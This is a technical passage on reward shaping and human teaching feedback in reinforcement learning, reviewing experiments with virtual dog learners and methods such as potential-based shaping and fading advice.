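The main evidence comes from *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). In its task, a virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, which the dog should avoid by going up twice and then right twice.

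### What a potential asks of a teacher

Suppose the four path tiles before the house have potentials of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, and the house has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, each step towards the house earns 0.5, which is the value of "Good dog!" on the scale in these experiments.

The teacher must then take away 0.5 for each step back along the path, even when the dog has only turned around.

The amounts also have to agree across routes. The dog can also reach the house in four steps through the garden, and the shaping rewards on that route must total 2 as well. If the teacher scolds the dog for entering the garden, other shaping rewards must make up for that amount by the time the dog reaches the house. A punishment that is never made up for has to be part of the task reward, so the teacher needs to keep shaping rewards and task rewards separate. Of the amounts for the 22 possible moves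 from the eight tiles before the house, a teacher with a potential in mind can choose at most eight freely, and those determine the other 14.

Finally, with a fixed potential, the rewards can't depend on how well the learner is doing. A teacher may change the potential during training, as described earlier, but the rewards and punishments must then change together. If praise for advances fades, so must the punishment for retreats. A teacher who fades only the praise is no longer using a potential, although the learner then has less reason to loop.

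### Two kinds of learner

Ho and colleagues compared two learners that a teacher might have in mind. A reward-maximising learner treats the teacher's feedback f as a quantity to collect, and picks the action with the highest Q:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

where the maximum is over its possible policies for later moves.

An action-signalling learner takes feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wants. It considers every target policy π∗ that the teacher might have in mind and updates its probability by Bayes' rule:

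P(π∗ | h) ∝ P(π∗) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π∗) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π∗) × …

Here h is the history of moves and feedback, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In each state, the learner adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend each action, then picks the action with the highest total, which is the one most likely to be right.

The learner also needs a rule for how teachers respond. In the experiments with live learners, feedback runs from −1 to 1, and the likelihood of feedback f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) after a right action and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) after a wrong one. If the teacher does nothing, f is 0, which is equally likely in both cases, so the learner gets no information from it.

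At the second tile of the path, the dog can go up, down or right. If the learner starts with no preference, each move has a one-third probability of being right. One biscuit for going up, worth 1, raises the probability for "up" to 79%, and a second raises it to 96%. The learner then has little left to find out about this tile and no reason to come back for more biscuits.

A reward-maximising learner does have a reason. Suppose the teacher gives a biscuit for every step forward and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the house earns a discounted total of about 3.9 biscuits, while stepping forward and back forever earns about 50. The reward-maximising learner therefore learns to pace, although the same feedback teaches the action-signalling learner the whole route. Ho and colleagues used these positive reward cycles to test how people think of feedback. Teachers should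 avoid or remove the cycles if they think of feedback as an incentive, but have no need to if they think of it as a message.

### Feedback for single moves

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 dogs of different colours, and each dog made one move. After each move, the participant set a slider between a mild shock (−1) and a few treats (1), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at 0.5. The dogs were different so that participants would judge each move without considering earlier ones.

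Participants also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback to no feedback. For example, 35 of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises. The researchers used these answers to check longer loops against each participant's own view of what a dog would want. By this standard, 36 of the 39 produced at least one positive reward cycle.

The researchers also totalled the feedback for a six-step loop they had chosen in advance. The dog goes up the path twice and right once, then down into the garden, down again, and left to the start. The average total was +1.20, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.61.

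A loop with a positive total can still be worth less than reaching the house, so Ho and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They computed the policy that would earn the most from each participant's feedback and checked whether a dog following that policy returned to a tile it had already visited. At γ = 0.99, it did for 38 of the 39 participants.

Discounting allows a true potential to give a small positive total reward for a loop, but not one as large as 1.20. At γ = 0.99, that total would require the starting tile to have a potential of about −20. The shaping rewards on the walk to the house would then have to add up to about 20, but four steps on this scale can add up to at most 4.

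Reluctance to punish doesn't explain the loops either, because participants used rewards and punishments about equally, with an average response of −0.03. They punished many moves, but the punishments didn't cancel the rewards around a loop.

The scale itself may have encouraged people to send messages, since praise and scolding are normally forms of communication. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants and two new scales. One had only physical feedback, ranging from a shock or a tap to a rub or a biscuit, and the other had only words, ranging from harsh scolding to strong praise. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one. The size of the responses did not differ reliably either.

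### Teachers who reward the tile

Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by how similar their feedback was. One cluster of 15 rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as the action-signalling account predicts. Another cluster of 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, including steps away from the house, and punished steps onto garden tiles. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, used a different measure of similarity and found two clusters of 17. It identified only one participant whose feedback would suit a reward-maximising learner.

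Ho and colleagues call the second pattern "state training". Most of these participants understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned the house when describing the goal in their own words. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or may have expected the dog to recognise path and garden as two kinds of place.

State training fits neither account well. A reward-maximising learner can collect praise in both directions, so it has even more reason to pace back and forth. An action-signalling learner receives praise for going forward and for going back, so the praise doesn't indicate the right move.

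The feedback resembles a potential in one respect, since it depends mostly on where the dog arrives. These teachers supply something like Φ(s′) but don't subtract Φ(s). A program could treat their ratings as potentials and take the differences, which would remove the loops. But if every path tile has the same rating, the differences along the path are zero. The shaping rewards would help the dog learn to leave the garden sooner, but not to find the house.

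### A dog that improves

A teacher might start with generous rewards and withdraw them once the dog knows the way. The first experiment couldn't show this because each dog made only one move, so Ho and colleagues ran two more in which participants taught one dog over several "game days". The dog followed a script, so it improved regardless of the feedback it received. Participants expected a bonus that depended on how well the dog later did on its own.

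In the first version, with 37 participants, the dog walked perfectly on days 6 and 7 and then made the six-step loop on day 8. In the second, with 41 participants, it walked perfectly for seven days before the loop.

| Experiment | Perfect days before the loop | Average total for the loop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dogs, one move each | none | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| One dog, eight days | 2 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
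| One dog, 13 days | 7 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

So teachers withdrew some of the reward. After two perfect days, 24 of the 37 still gave a positive total for the loop, according to the 2015 report. After seven, the average total was indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the change seems to come from smaller rewards. On the day of the loop, the average reward for a right step on the path was about 0.65 in the shorter experiment and 0.43 in the longer one. The loop contains three such steps, so by subtraction, the total reward for its other three moves was roughly −1.3 in the shorter experiment and −1.1 in the longer one. Punishment therefore didn't become harsher.

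The zero total for this loop is an average over people whose totals were above and below zero, and it covers only one loop, so it doesn't show that the feedback had become a potential difference. With a reward of 0.43 for a step forward, going back and forth along the path still gives a positive total unless the reward for a step back is below −0.43. Ho and colleagues did not test steps back after the dog had learned the task.

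The fading also shows that participants' rewards depended on the learner's performance. Participants judged the dog's ability accurately. In the shorter experiment, their daily ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the dog would choose the right move, and as the dog became reliable, they gave smaller rewards for the same step. A fixed potential doesn't allow this reduction, even though the reduction made the loop less attractive.

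### Learners that act on the feedback

The scripted dog never exploited a loop, so its teachers had no reason to fix one. In the last three experiments, each with 180 participants, the learner changed its behaviour after every response. Participants taught it for ten days of up to ten steps each, using five buttons instead of the slider.

Each participant taught one of six learners. Two were action-signalling and differed in which policies they assigned high probability at the start. The other four maximised reward; two used Q-learning, and two had a map of the grid and planned a new best route after each response. In each of these two pairs, one learner started with neutral estimates and the other with optimistic ones.

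Before recruiting anyone, the researchers used simulated teachers to check that all six learners could learn the task in the time available. Simulated teachers that rewarded only arriving at the house, and punished steps into the garden or back along the path, succeeded with all six. Those that also rewarded each correct move succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

Real participants got results like those of the second kind of simulated teacher. They taught the action-signalling dogs to walk to the house. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path, but generally kept collecting rewards there and didn't enter the house. The same difference appeared when the learners made no random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

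Teachers had less success with the learners that planned from a map than with those that used Q-learning. We would expect this if the feedback contained loops that earned net positive reward, because a planner finds them faster. Some of the Q-learning dogs reached the house only because they had settled into a habit before discovering that pacing earned more reward.

Participants kept giving the exploitable rewards. The average reward for a correct step along the path, excluding the last step, started at 0.6 to 0.7 and fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 a day. Ho and colleagues found no sign that this reward fell faster for learners that were exploiting it. In the first of the three experiments, the planning learners even received slightly larger rewards than the Q-learning ones.

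The comparison covers only the rewards for right steps. A teacher could also have stopped the looping by keeping those rewards the same and punishing retreats more heavily. But the learners kept looping, so any extra punishment was too small.

### Silence, encouragement and the learner's past

Outside the laboratory, teachers can also stop responding. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Any user could reward or punish it by typing a command, and it also counted a hug or a spanking as weaker feedback.

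Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 responded 20 times or fewer. One user, User M, gave 594 responses, almost a fifth of the total.

Cobot learned User M's preferences well. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which people announce that they agree with a phrase, and the policy for that user chose them with probability 0.99. Yet User M gave less feedback over time, as did another dedicated teacher whose preferences Cobot had also learned. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, so it was getting worse by the usual measure.

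Isbell and colleagues suggest that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour. Users also got bored with features that were no longer new, and the data can't fully separate the two causes. Either way, the same action received less reward later on. Cobot's actions did not lead towards a goal, so the study can't show whether people penalise moves away from one. It does suggest that rewards commonly fade when people teach by choice, in their own time.

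In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people training a simulated robot with rewards used them to guide the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one.

A standard learner credits a reward to the move it has just made. If an owner praises the dog at the corner of the path to encourage it to turn right, the learner credits the praise to the upward step that brought the dog there. If the owner praises the dog after a mistake to keep its spirits up, the mistake earns a reward. The total reward then depends on how much encouragement the dog seems to need, which a potential cannot represent.

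Part of this problem comes from the controls. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that people could guide it directly, and a second user study found significant improvements on several measures of learning. In later work, they added a button only for motivation, and teachers then used the reward channel less for encouragement. People may therefore give more consistent rewards when they have separate ways to give guidance and encouragement.

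A teacher's response can also depend on how the learner arrived at its choice. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) asked 243 people to help a partner find one valuable object among 64. The objects differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern, each with two values. Teachers could help only by rating each choice on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

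The partner was a program that made the same first three choices for everyone. It chose an object with no feature right, then one with the right shape, then one with the right shape and colour. Its fourth choice always had two features right, but which two differed between three groups. The table gives the average feedback on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Features right on the fourth choice | Average feedback |
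|---|---|
| Shape (right twice before) and pattern (new) | −0.27 |
| Colour (right once before) and pattern (new) | −0.93 |
| Tone and pattern (both new) | −1.32 |

A potential based on the number of features still wrong would give all three groups the same reward, because they moved from the same object to objects equally far from the target. The teachers were harshest with the learner that had given up both of its earlier gains. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers try to establish common ground with a learner and then build on it.

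Another explanation is possible, because the learner always kept shape the longest. A potential that assigned a higher value to shape than to colour, and to colour than to tone, would produce the same order without depending on the past. Sarin and Cushman acknowledge that shape and colour may be more noticeable than the other features. An experiment that swapped the features between groups could distinguish between the two explanations.

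### What follows from the loops

Ho and colleagues conclude that people's rewards contain loops that a reward-maximising learner would exploit, and that people give rewards as messages. These two conclusions need different amounts of evidence.

The loops show that these rewards were not potential differences, whatever the teachers intended. They are weaker evidence that the teachers meant the rewards as messages, because people who intend rewards as incentives also create loops by accident. Randløv and Alstrøm knew that their bicycle learner maximised reward, and it still rode in circles. Ho and colleagues call such loops a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

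The experiments with live learners partly rule this out, because participants watched the dog pace for days and kept rewarding it. But they may not have worked out why it was pacing. Someone who expects rewards to work may think a dog that hesitates outside the house needs more encouragement. The success with action-signalling learners shows that the feedback suited those learners, but it is only indirect evidence of what the teachers had in mind.

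Other research supports the idea that people treat feedback as a message. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, people took criticism as a good sign and praise as a bad one when they believed the teacher knew their ability. People who punished a wrongdoer were satisfied only if the wrongdoer signalled that they had understood the message. These findings concern adults responding to other adults, so they don't show whether a dog owner thinks the same way.

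The task was also designed to produce loops. Every move in the grid is reversible until the dog enters the house, and an ordinary way of marking right and wrong moves creates a loop. In a task whose steps can't be undone, such as baking a cake, the same teacher would create fewer loops. The figure of 38 in 39 therefore shows what happens when loops are easy to create, not how often human feedback goes wrong in general.

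The dogs were imaginary and had no wishes of their own. A real dog gets tired, and a teacher may reasonably count on that. The six-step loop earned 1.20, so deducting more than 0.20 per step for the dog's effort would make the loop's total reward negative. The same deduction wouldn't stop a dog from walking back and forth for a teacher who praises every step on the path.

Teaching was almost no burden for the participants, since virtual biscuits are free and they had little else to do. Ho and colleagues say their analysis leaves out the burden of teaching. Cobot's users, who could ignore it, responded to about one action in 20. Sparse feedback could reduce the reward for pacing if people praise less to save effort, or increase it if they stop bothering to punish retreats.

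The participants were also mostly ordinary people recruited online, and skilled animal trainers may do better. Skinner's trainer, for example, keeps raising the standard, so the dog soon gains nothing by looking away from the cupboard and back, and the loop disappears without punishment for retreat. Ho and colleagues asked the teachers of the improving dog whether they had trained dogs before, but don't report whether experience made a difference.

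Even so, a trainer who phases rewards out and never penalises retreats isn't using a potential. The method can work with a reward-maximising learner because the trainer watches for when a reward is no longer needed. A program that stored those rewards and replayed them later on a fixed schedule would bring the loop back.

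## The assumption that shaping should leave the best policy unchanged

Leaving the best policy unchanged is not always desirable, even when a program can do it. In the corridor with the side passage, the passage is worth 99 under the task reward and the corridor is worth 97. Suppose a teacher keeps rewarding the learner for taking the corridor. If the teacher wrongly believes that the passage is blocked, the learner should still end up using the passage. But if the teacher knows that the passage is wet and will damage the robot, which the task reward leaves out, the learner should end up using the corridor.

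With policy invariance, the learner ends up in the passage both times. Invariance protects the learner from bad advice if the teacher is only advising on a known goal, but it discards any part of the goal that the teacher's rewards convey. The rewards are identical in the two cases, so an algorithm that receives only the rewards cannot determine which case applies.

### When the teacher's rewards are the only rewards

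The loss is total when there is no task reward. Set R to zero everywhere and suppose the teacher's rewards are potential differences. The return of any policy from state s₀ is then

E[(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …] = −Φ(s₀)

by the telescoping sum from earlier, under the same conditions. The right-hand side does not depend on the policy. Every policy therefore has the same return, every policy is optimal, and the advantage of every action is zero. The teacher has taught the learner nothing about what to do.

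For example, suppose the tiles on the virtual dog's path have potentials of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, the house has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.99. A dog that walks straight to the house earns a discounted total of 2. A dog that sits on the first tile forever earns 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02 per step, which also gives a discounted total of 2.

A learner may still walk to the house for a while, because a potential acts like initial value estimates that favour the path. If it stops exploring early, it may keep doing so. But no reward makes walking there better than sitting still, and a learner that keeps exploring will eventually value both equally.

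A nonzero potential at the house would make a difference because the learner would keep that amount at the end, but the potential would then act as a task reward for reaching the house.

This result does not apply to real teachers, because their rewards are not potential differences. A designer might want to convert those rewards into potential differences so that the learner can't keep collecting reward by repeating a loop. But if the task has no reward R of its own, the conversion also removes what the teacher was trying to teach, because every policy is then equally good.

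### Potentials for actions

The conversion makes more sense if R is present and correct. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), an ideal method would accept any reward function as advice, leave the best policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good. Ordinary potentials fail the first requirement because they rate states, whereas people often want to comment on actions.

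Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan took a step towards it in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action as well:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the learner takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. The shaped value of an action is therefore its task value minus its potential, and the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one.

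Suppose a teacher advises going right at position 2 of the original corridor by giving that action a potential of 5 and every other action a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the task values are 98 for right and 96 for left. Shaping changes them to 93 and 96, so a learner that picks the higher value goes left, against both the advice and the task reward. The learner earns 5 for arriving at position 2 with right selected as its next action, then loses 5 if it goes right but avoids that loss if it goes left instead.

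The learner must therefore add the potential back by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which gives 98 and 96 again. At the start of training, when all estimates are zero, the same rule gives 5 for right and 0 for left, so the learner follows the advice. By the end, each estimate is lower than the action's value under the original reward by exactly Φ(s, a), so adding the potential back cancels the advice.

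### Potentials that change over time

A teacher who wants to revise the advice during training can do so without changing the best policy, as long as the learner loses on leaving a state what it gained on arriving there. Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2012, under conditions like those for a fixed potential. The total shaping reward from a given starting state is minus that state's first potential, however often the teacher changes the other potentials.

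Bahrpeyma points out that this permits updates from almost any source, including human feedback, but that stored experience can break the pairing. Suppose a robot entered and left the kitchen while the kitchen's potential was 1, and the teacher later raised that potential to 5. If the program updates only the stored reward for entering, the robot appears to gain 4 on every visit (ignoring discounting). Recomputing both rewards with the current potential avoids this error, though the learner's target still moves each time the potential changes.

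The guarantee is also limited when the potential depends on the learner, as it would if a teacher praised a learner less after it improved. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee then applies to a larger process whose state includes the learner's progress or history. It does not automatically extend to policies that see only the original states.

When there is no task reward, a teacher gains no lasting influence by revising the potentials during learning instead of fixing them in advance. The total shaping reward still does not depend on the policy, even if the teacher revises the potentials every minute.

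### Learning a potential from any reward

Both extensions still require someone to supply a potential, and expressing advice as a potential can cancel it out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the learner then repeats it, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the learner gets no extra reward for doing what the expert wanted.

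Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed in 2015 that the expert should write the desired rewards directly and let the program find a potential to match. Let H(s, a) be the expert's reward for an action. The method works as follows:

1. The program reverses the sign of the expert's reward, giving −H.
2. It learns a second set of action values, Φ(s, a), from these reversed rewards. After each move, it shifts Φ(s, a) towards −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) by a fraction β.
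3. It uses the changing values as a potential and pays the learner γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), with the updated Φ for the new state and the old Φ for the previous one.
4. The learner learns its main action values, Q, from the task reward plus this payment.

The reversed sign makes the payment match the expert's reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies its own Bellman equation, Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]. Rearranging gives

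γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a)

so the learner receives H on average. For example, if an expert gives 1 for every step along an endless path and γ = 0.9, then Φ settles at −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Each step pays 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, as the expert wanted.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the learner could choose actions without the correction. They calculated that shaping changes each action's value by −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, this change is zero and the learner has nothing to add back.

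The first test used a 20-by-20 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, and an expert's reward of 1 for every move right or down. If this reward is added directly, a learner can collect more of it by looping than by walking to the goal. At γ = 0.99, stepping right and back forever earns a discounted total of about 50, while a direct 38-move walk earns about 32 from the expert's rewards. Learners that received the reward directly got worse over 100 episodes. Learners with the learned potential reached the goal significantly sooner than those without advice.

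The second test was cart-pole, in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The expert's reward was 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps, out of a possible 10,000, that learners kept the pole up in the last tenth of training.

| Extra reward | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
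| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Expert's reward, added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Expert's reward, used as the potential itself | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the expert's reward | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potential did best in both columns, but the advice in both tasks came from a simple rule that pointed towards good behaviour. Harutyunyan and colleagues didn't test bad advice, and they left rewards given by people, which are less consistent, to future work.

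### Why the guarantee fails

The method's guarantee is too strong. Once the potential has converged, the learner receives, on average, the expert's own reward. But the 1999 theorem implies that an arbitrary reward can change the best policy, so a learner that maximises the total reward is not guaranteed to keep the original best policy.

Behboudian and colleagues, who included Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The original calculation adds up the shaping rewards from the first move of training, which leaves −Φ₀. That is correct for the first state and action, but the learner also needs values for later moves. If we start the sum at time t, the terms cancel in the same way and leave −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time. Starting Φ at zero doesn't remove this term, because Φ has moved away from zero by then.

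The learner's values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a). Since Φ is built from the expert's rewards, negated, −Φₜ approaches the total reward the learner can expect from the expert. Choosing the action with the highest value then maximises the task reward and the expert's reward together, as with a plain bonus. The expert still fully influences the policy at the end of training.

The counterexample is a two-by-two grid in which reaching the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. A bad expert gives 1 for each step away from the goal. Even with a discount factor of 0.3, which makes distant rewards almost worthless, a learner beside the goal earns more by following the bad advice. It earns 1 for stepping into the goal, but 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.1, from the expert for stepping away and back forever.

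Over 50 runs, learners using the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, though learners without advice found it. Behboudian and colleagues tried starting with random moves 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, but more exploration did not fix the problem.

The flaw doesn't explain why the same method escaped the loop in the 20-by-20 grid. One possible reason is that the learning rate for the main task shrank quickly there, so the learner may have settled on a good route before the potential fully reflected the expert's reward.

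### A correction that makes good advice harmful

The obvious fix, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan required, is to add the current potential back and choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). Learners in the small grid then found the best policy despite the bad expert.

Behboudian and colleagues then switched to a good expert, who gave a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal. To their surprise, corrected learners took longer to learn than learners with no advice.

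The first few updates show why. Suppose Q and Φ both start at zero, β = 0.1, and the learner makes a move that the expert rewards with 1. Φ for that move falls to −0.1. The shaping reward uses the old value of Φ, which was zero, so Q doesn't change. The corrected score for the move is now 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, while untried moves still score 0, so the learner has become less likely to repeat the move that the expert rewarded.

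The effect lasts as long as Φ keeps falling, because Q reflects older, less negative versions of it. In the journal version, Behboudian and colleagues report that the potential of one advised move in the small grid was −0.15 after 10 episodes, −0.65 after 30, −1.14 after 50 and −1.22 after 60. The corrected learners began to find the best policy around episode 50, when the potential was levelling off. By then Q and Φ nearly cancelled, so the advice no longer pushed the learner.

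### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The learner learns Q from the task reward only, and separately learns Φ from the expert's reversed rewards. It uses the advice only to choose actions, picking the one with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the learner chooses actions using Q alone. If it keeps exploring enough, Q converges to the correct task values under the usual conditions for Sarsa.

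In the small grid, the method found the best policy with either expert. Good advice sped up learning only slightly, since learners without advice also solved the task within a few episodes. The benefit was clearer in the 20-by-20 grid, cart-pole and Mountain Car, where learners with faded advice improved faster than unadvised learners and those using the corrected 2015 method. The experiments in these larger tasks used only good advice.

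Someone still has to choose C, and the best value depends on how good the advice is. Of the values tried in the small grid, 5 was best for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, though the choice barely mattered with the good expert. Even C = 50 only delayed success with the bad expert, and the learners found the best policy soon after the advice ended.

In the corridor example with the side passage, suppose the learner already has accurate values of 99 for the passage and 97 for the corridor, and the teacher's rewards for the corridor are worth 10 before fading. The learner takes the corridor while 10ξ is greater than 2, the difference between the two values. With C = 50, that lasts for about 40 episodes, after which it takes the passage for good. If the teacher was wrong about the blockage, the learner loses 2 points in each of those episodes. If the teacher was right about the wet floor,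 the robot stays dry during those episodes and then starts getting damaged.

At the end of training, then, the teacher affects the learner only through the experiences its advice produced. Those may help a great deal if the advice led the learner to a goal it would not have found by itself. But if R is zero, Q is also zero for every action, and the learner has no basis for choosing between actions once the advice has faded.

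### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Exploration bonuses, which reward a learner for reaching unfamiliar states, pose the same problem as human rewards. They change with the learner's history, as human praise often does, and can distract the learner from the task. In one well-known example, a learner keeps watching a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert almost any bonus into a safe one by taking it all back at the end. The learner receives its bonuses as usual until the last move of the episode. It then loses an amount that brings their discounted total to zero. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on each of the first three moves of a four-move episode, the final deduction is

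1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9 = 3.72

Discounted back to the first move, this is 2.71, the same as the three bonuses together.

The method leaves the best policy unchanged because, at any point in an episode, the future bonuses and the final deduction add up to minus the bonuses already received, adjusted for discounting, and the learner can no longer change those past bonuses. This requires that episodes end and that later actions cannot change an earlier bonus. The second condition holds if a teacher responds only to what the learner has done so far, but fails if the teacher waits for the outcome and then revises the bonuses for earlier moves.

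If the total is always zero, the bonus can help only until the learner learns to expect the deduction. Forbes and colleagues took this into account when they designed the delay. They also found that the large deduction at the end could teach the learner to avoid places where episodes finish, such as the goal. Their "normalised" version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so the final adjustment averages about zero.

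They tested both versions in DoorKey-8×8 with a bonus that shrank each time the learner revisited a position in the same episode. The table shows how many training steps, in millions, learners took to reach the goal consistently, with the average length of their later episodes in brackets.

| Bonus size and γ | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Repaid bonus | Repaid bonus, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
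| 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 2.95 (35.9) | 1.46 (37.3) | 2.29 (37.1) | 1.67 (36.4) |
| 0.02, γ = 0.995 | never | 2.88 (60.5) | never | 1.67 (51.8) |
| 0.025, γ = 0.995 | never | 6.07 (62.0) | never | 1.26 (51.2) |

The normalised version was faster than the ordinary bonus and led to shorter routes when the bonuses were larger, but it was slightly slower with the smallest bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easier conditions the learner may learn that the bonus is worthless before it learns the task. The version without normalisation solved the task only with the smallest bonus, although it too preserves the best policy in theory.

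If a teacher praised the learner for using the corridor, the same conversion would subtract that reward when the learner reached the goal, so the passage would still be the better route by 2.

### Changing only the rewards that conflict with the task

A deduction at the end becomes unmanageably large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first move of a 1,000-move episode requires a final deduction of about 23,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw the effect of such deductions in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires long exploration before scoring. Learners whose bonuses were deducted at the end never scored. Deducting each bonus one step after it was given worked better, but those learners still did worse than learners with an ordinary bonus.

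The researchers also tried fading the bonus, reducing it to zero by the halfway point of training. Performance was good at first, fell sharply as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. Behboudian and colleagues' method is slightly different because it fades advice about actions instead of a bonus within the reward. Still, the result suggests that some learners need guidance for longer than a schedule allows, even when the task reward is correct.

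The 2025 method keeps the bonus throughout training and changes it only where it conflicts with the task reward. The learner keeps separate value estimates for the task and for the bonus. For each move, it checks the action's advantage under the task reward alone:

- If the advantage is negative, the program reduces the bonus just enough to keep the action looking worse than the policy's average.
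- If the advantage is zero or positive, the program raises the bonus, if necessary, until the action looks at least as good as the average.

Suppose the learner currently takes the side passage and the teacher offers a reward of 10 for stepping into the corridor instead, with no other bonuses to come. The corridor step has a task advantage of 97 − 99 = −2. The program cuts the teacher's reward to slightly less than 2, so the passage still looks better. It would leave a reward of 1 unchanged, because that is too small to change the choice. If the teacher punished the learner for entering the passage, the program would cancel the punishment.

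This method doesn't need episodes to end, and bonuses may depend on later actions, but its proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that won't settle on a policy when a small change would be clearly better. Estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tried phasing in the correction. That version scored significantly higher than the ordinary bonus in Montezuma's Revenge (p = 0.038), and all versions of the method beat the faded bonus.

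Here the teacher's rewards continue to the end of training, unlike with fading, but they can never outweigh the task reward. If R is zero, no action has a negative task advantage. With exact optimal values, the program would raise the rewards for the actions the teacher likes less until all actions were equally good, and the agent would again have no reason to choose the actions the teacher prefers.

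### Ties and limited overrides

Policy invariance can be stricter than a designer needs because it also preserves ties. Suppose a child has two equally short routes to the bathroom, one of them across a white carpet, and the task reward depends only on the number of steps. A teacher can praise the route around the carpet without asking the child to give up any task reward. But a method that preserves the full set of best policies must keep the two routes equally good. The 2025 method explicitly requires all the best actions for the task to remain tied.

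A designer could require only that shaping reduce task return by at most a chosen amount. The earlier bound on once-only bonuses guarantees this without a potential function. If the shaping rewards are never negative and total at most B per episode, they reduce task return by at most B, and any B above zero is enough to break a tie between policies with equal task return.

A larger B lets the teacher overrule the task reward, within limits. In the corridor with the side passage, a teacher who can give at most 1 raises the corridor's total from 97 to 98, so the learner still takes the passage. A teacher who can give 5 raises it to 102, so the learner takes the corridor and gives up 2 in task return. This influence doesn't fade while the learner keeps training on the combined reward. The designer choosing B must decide how much task return to risk on the teacher's judgment, which is easier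 with some idea of why the teacher disagrees with the task reward.

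## Treating human rewards as judgments of actions

A learner can treat each reward from a teacher as a judgment of the action it has just taken, rather than as a quantity to maximise, and use that judgment the next time it faces the same choice. This removes the incentive to repeat loops of rewarded actions, because the learner gains nothing from another reward for a step it has already learned is right.

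In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues draw this distinction for human learners. With what they call reward feedback, the learner experiences the teacher's response as good or bad in itself and looks for actions that bring more good responses. With value feedback, the learner takes the response as information about the action's value, meaning the rewards the action will eventually lead to.

### Why behaviour lasts after the teacher leaves

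One of their examples is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she treats his praise as a reward to collect, sharing is worthwhile only while he is there to give it. Suppose her estimate for sharing has reached 1, and each experience moves it a tenth of the way towards the reward she receives. After ten occasions without praise, the estimate has fallen to 0.35, a decline psychologists call extinction.

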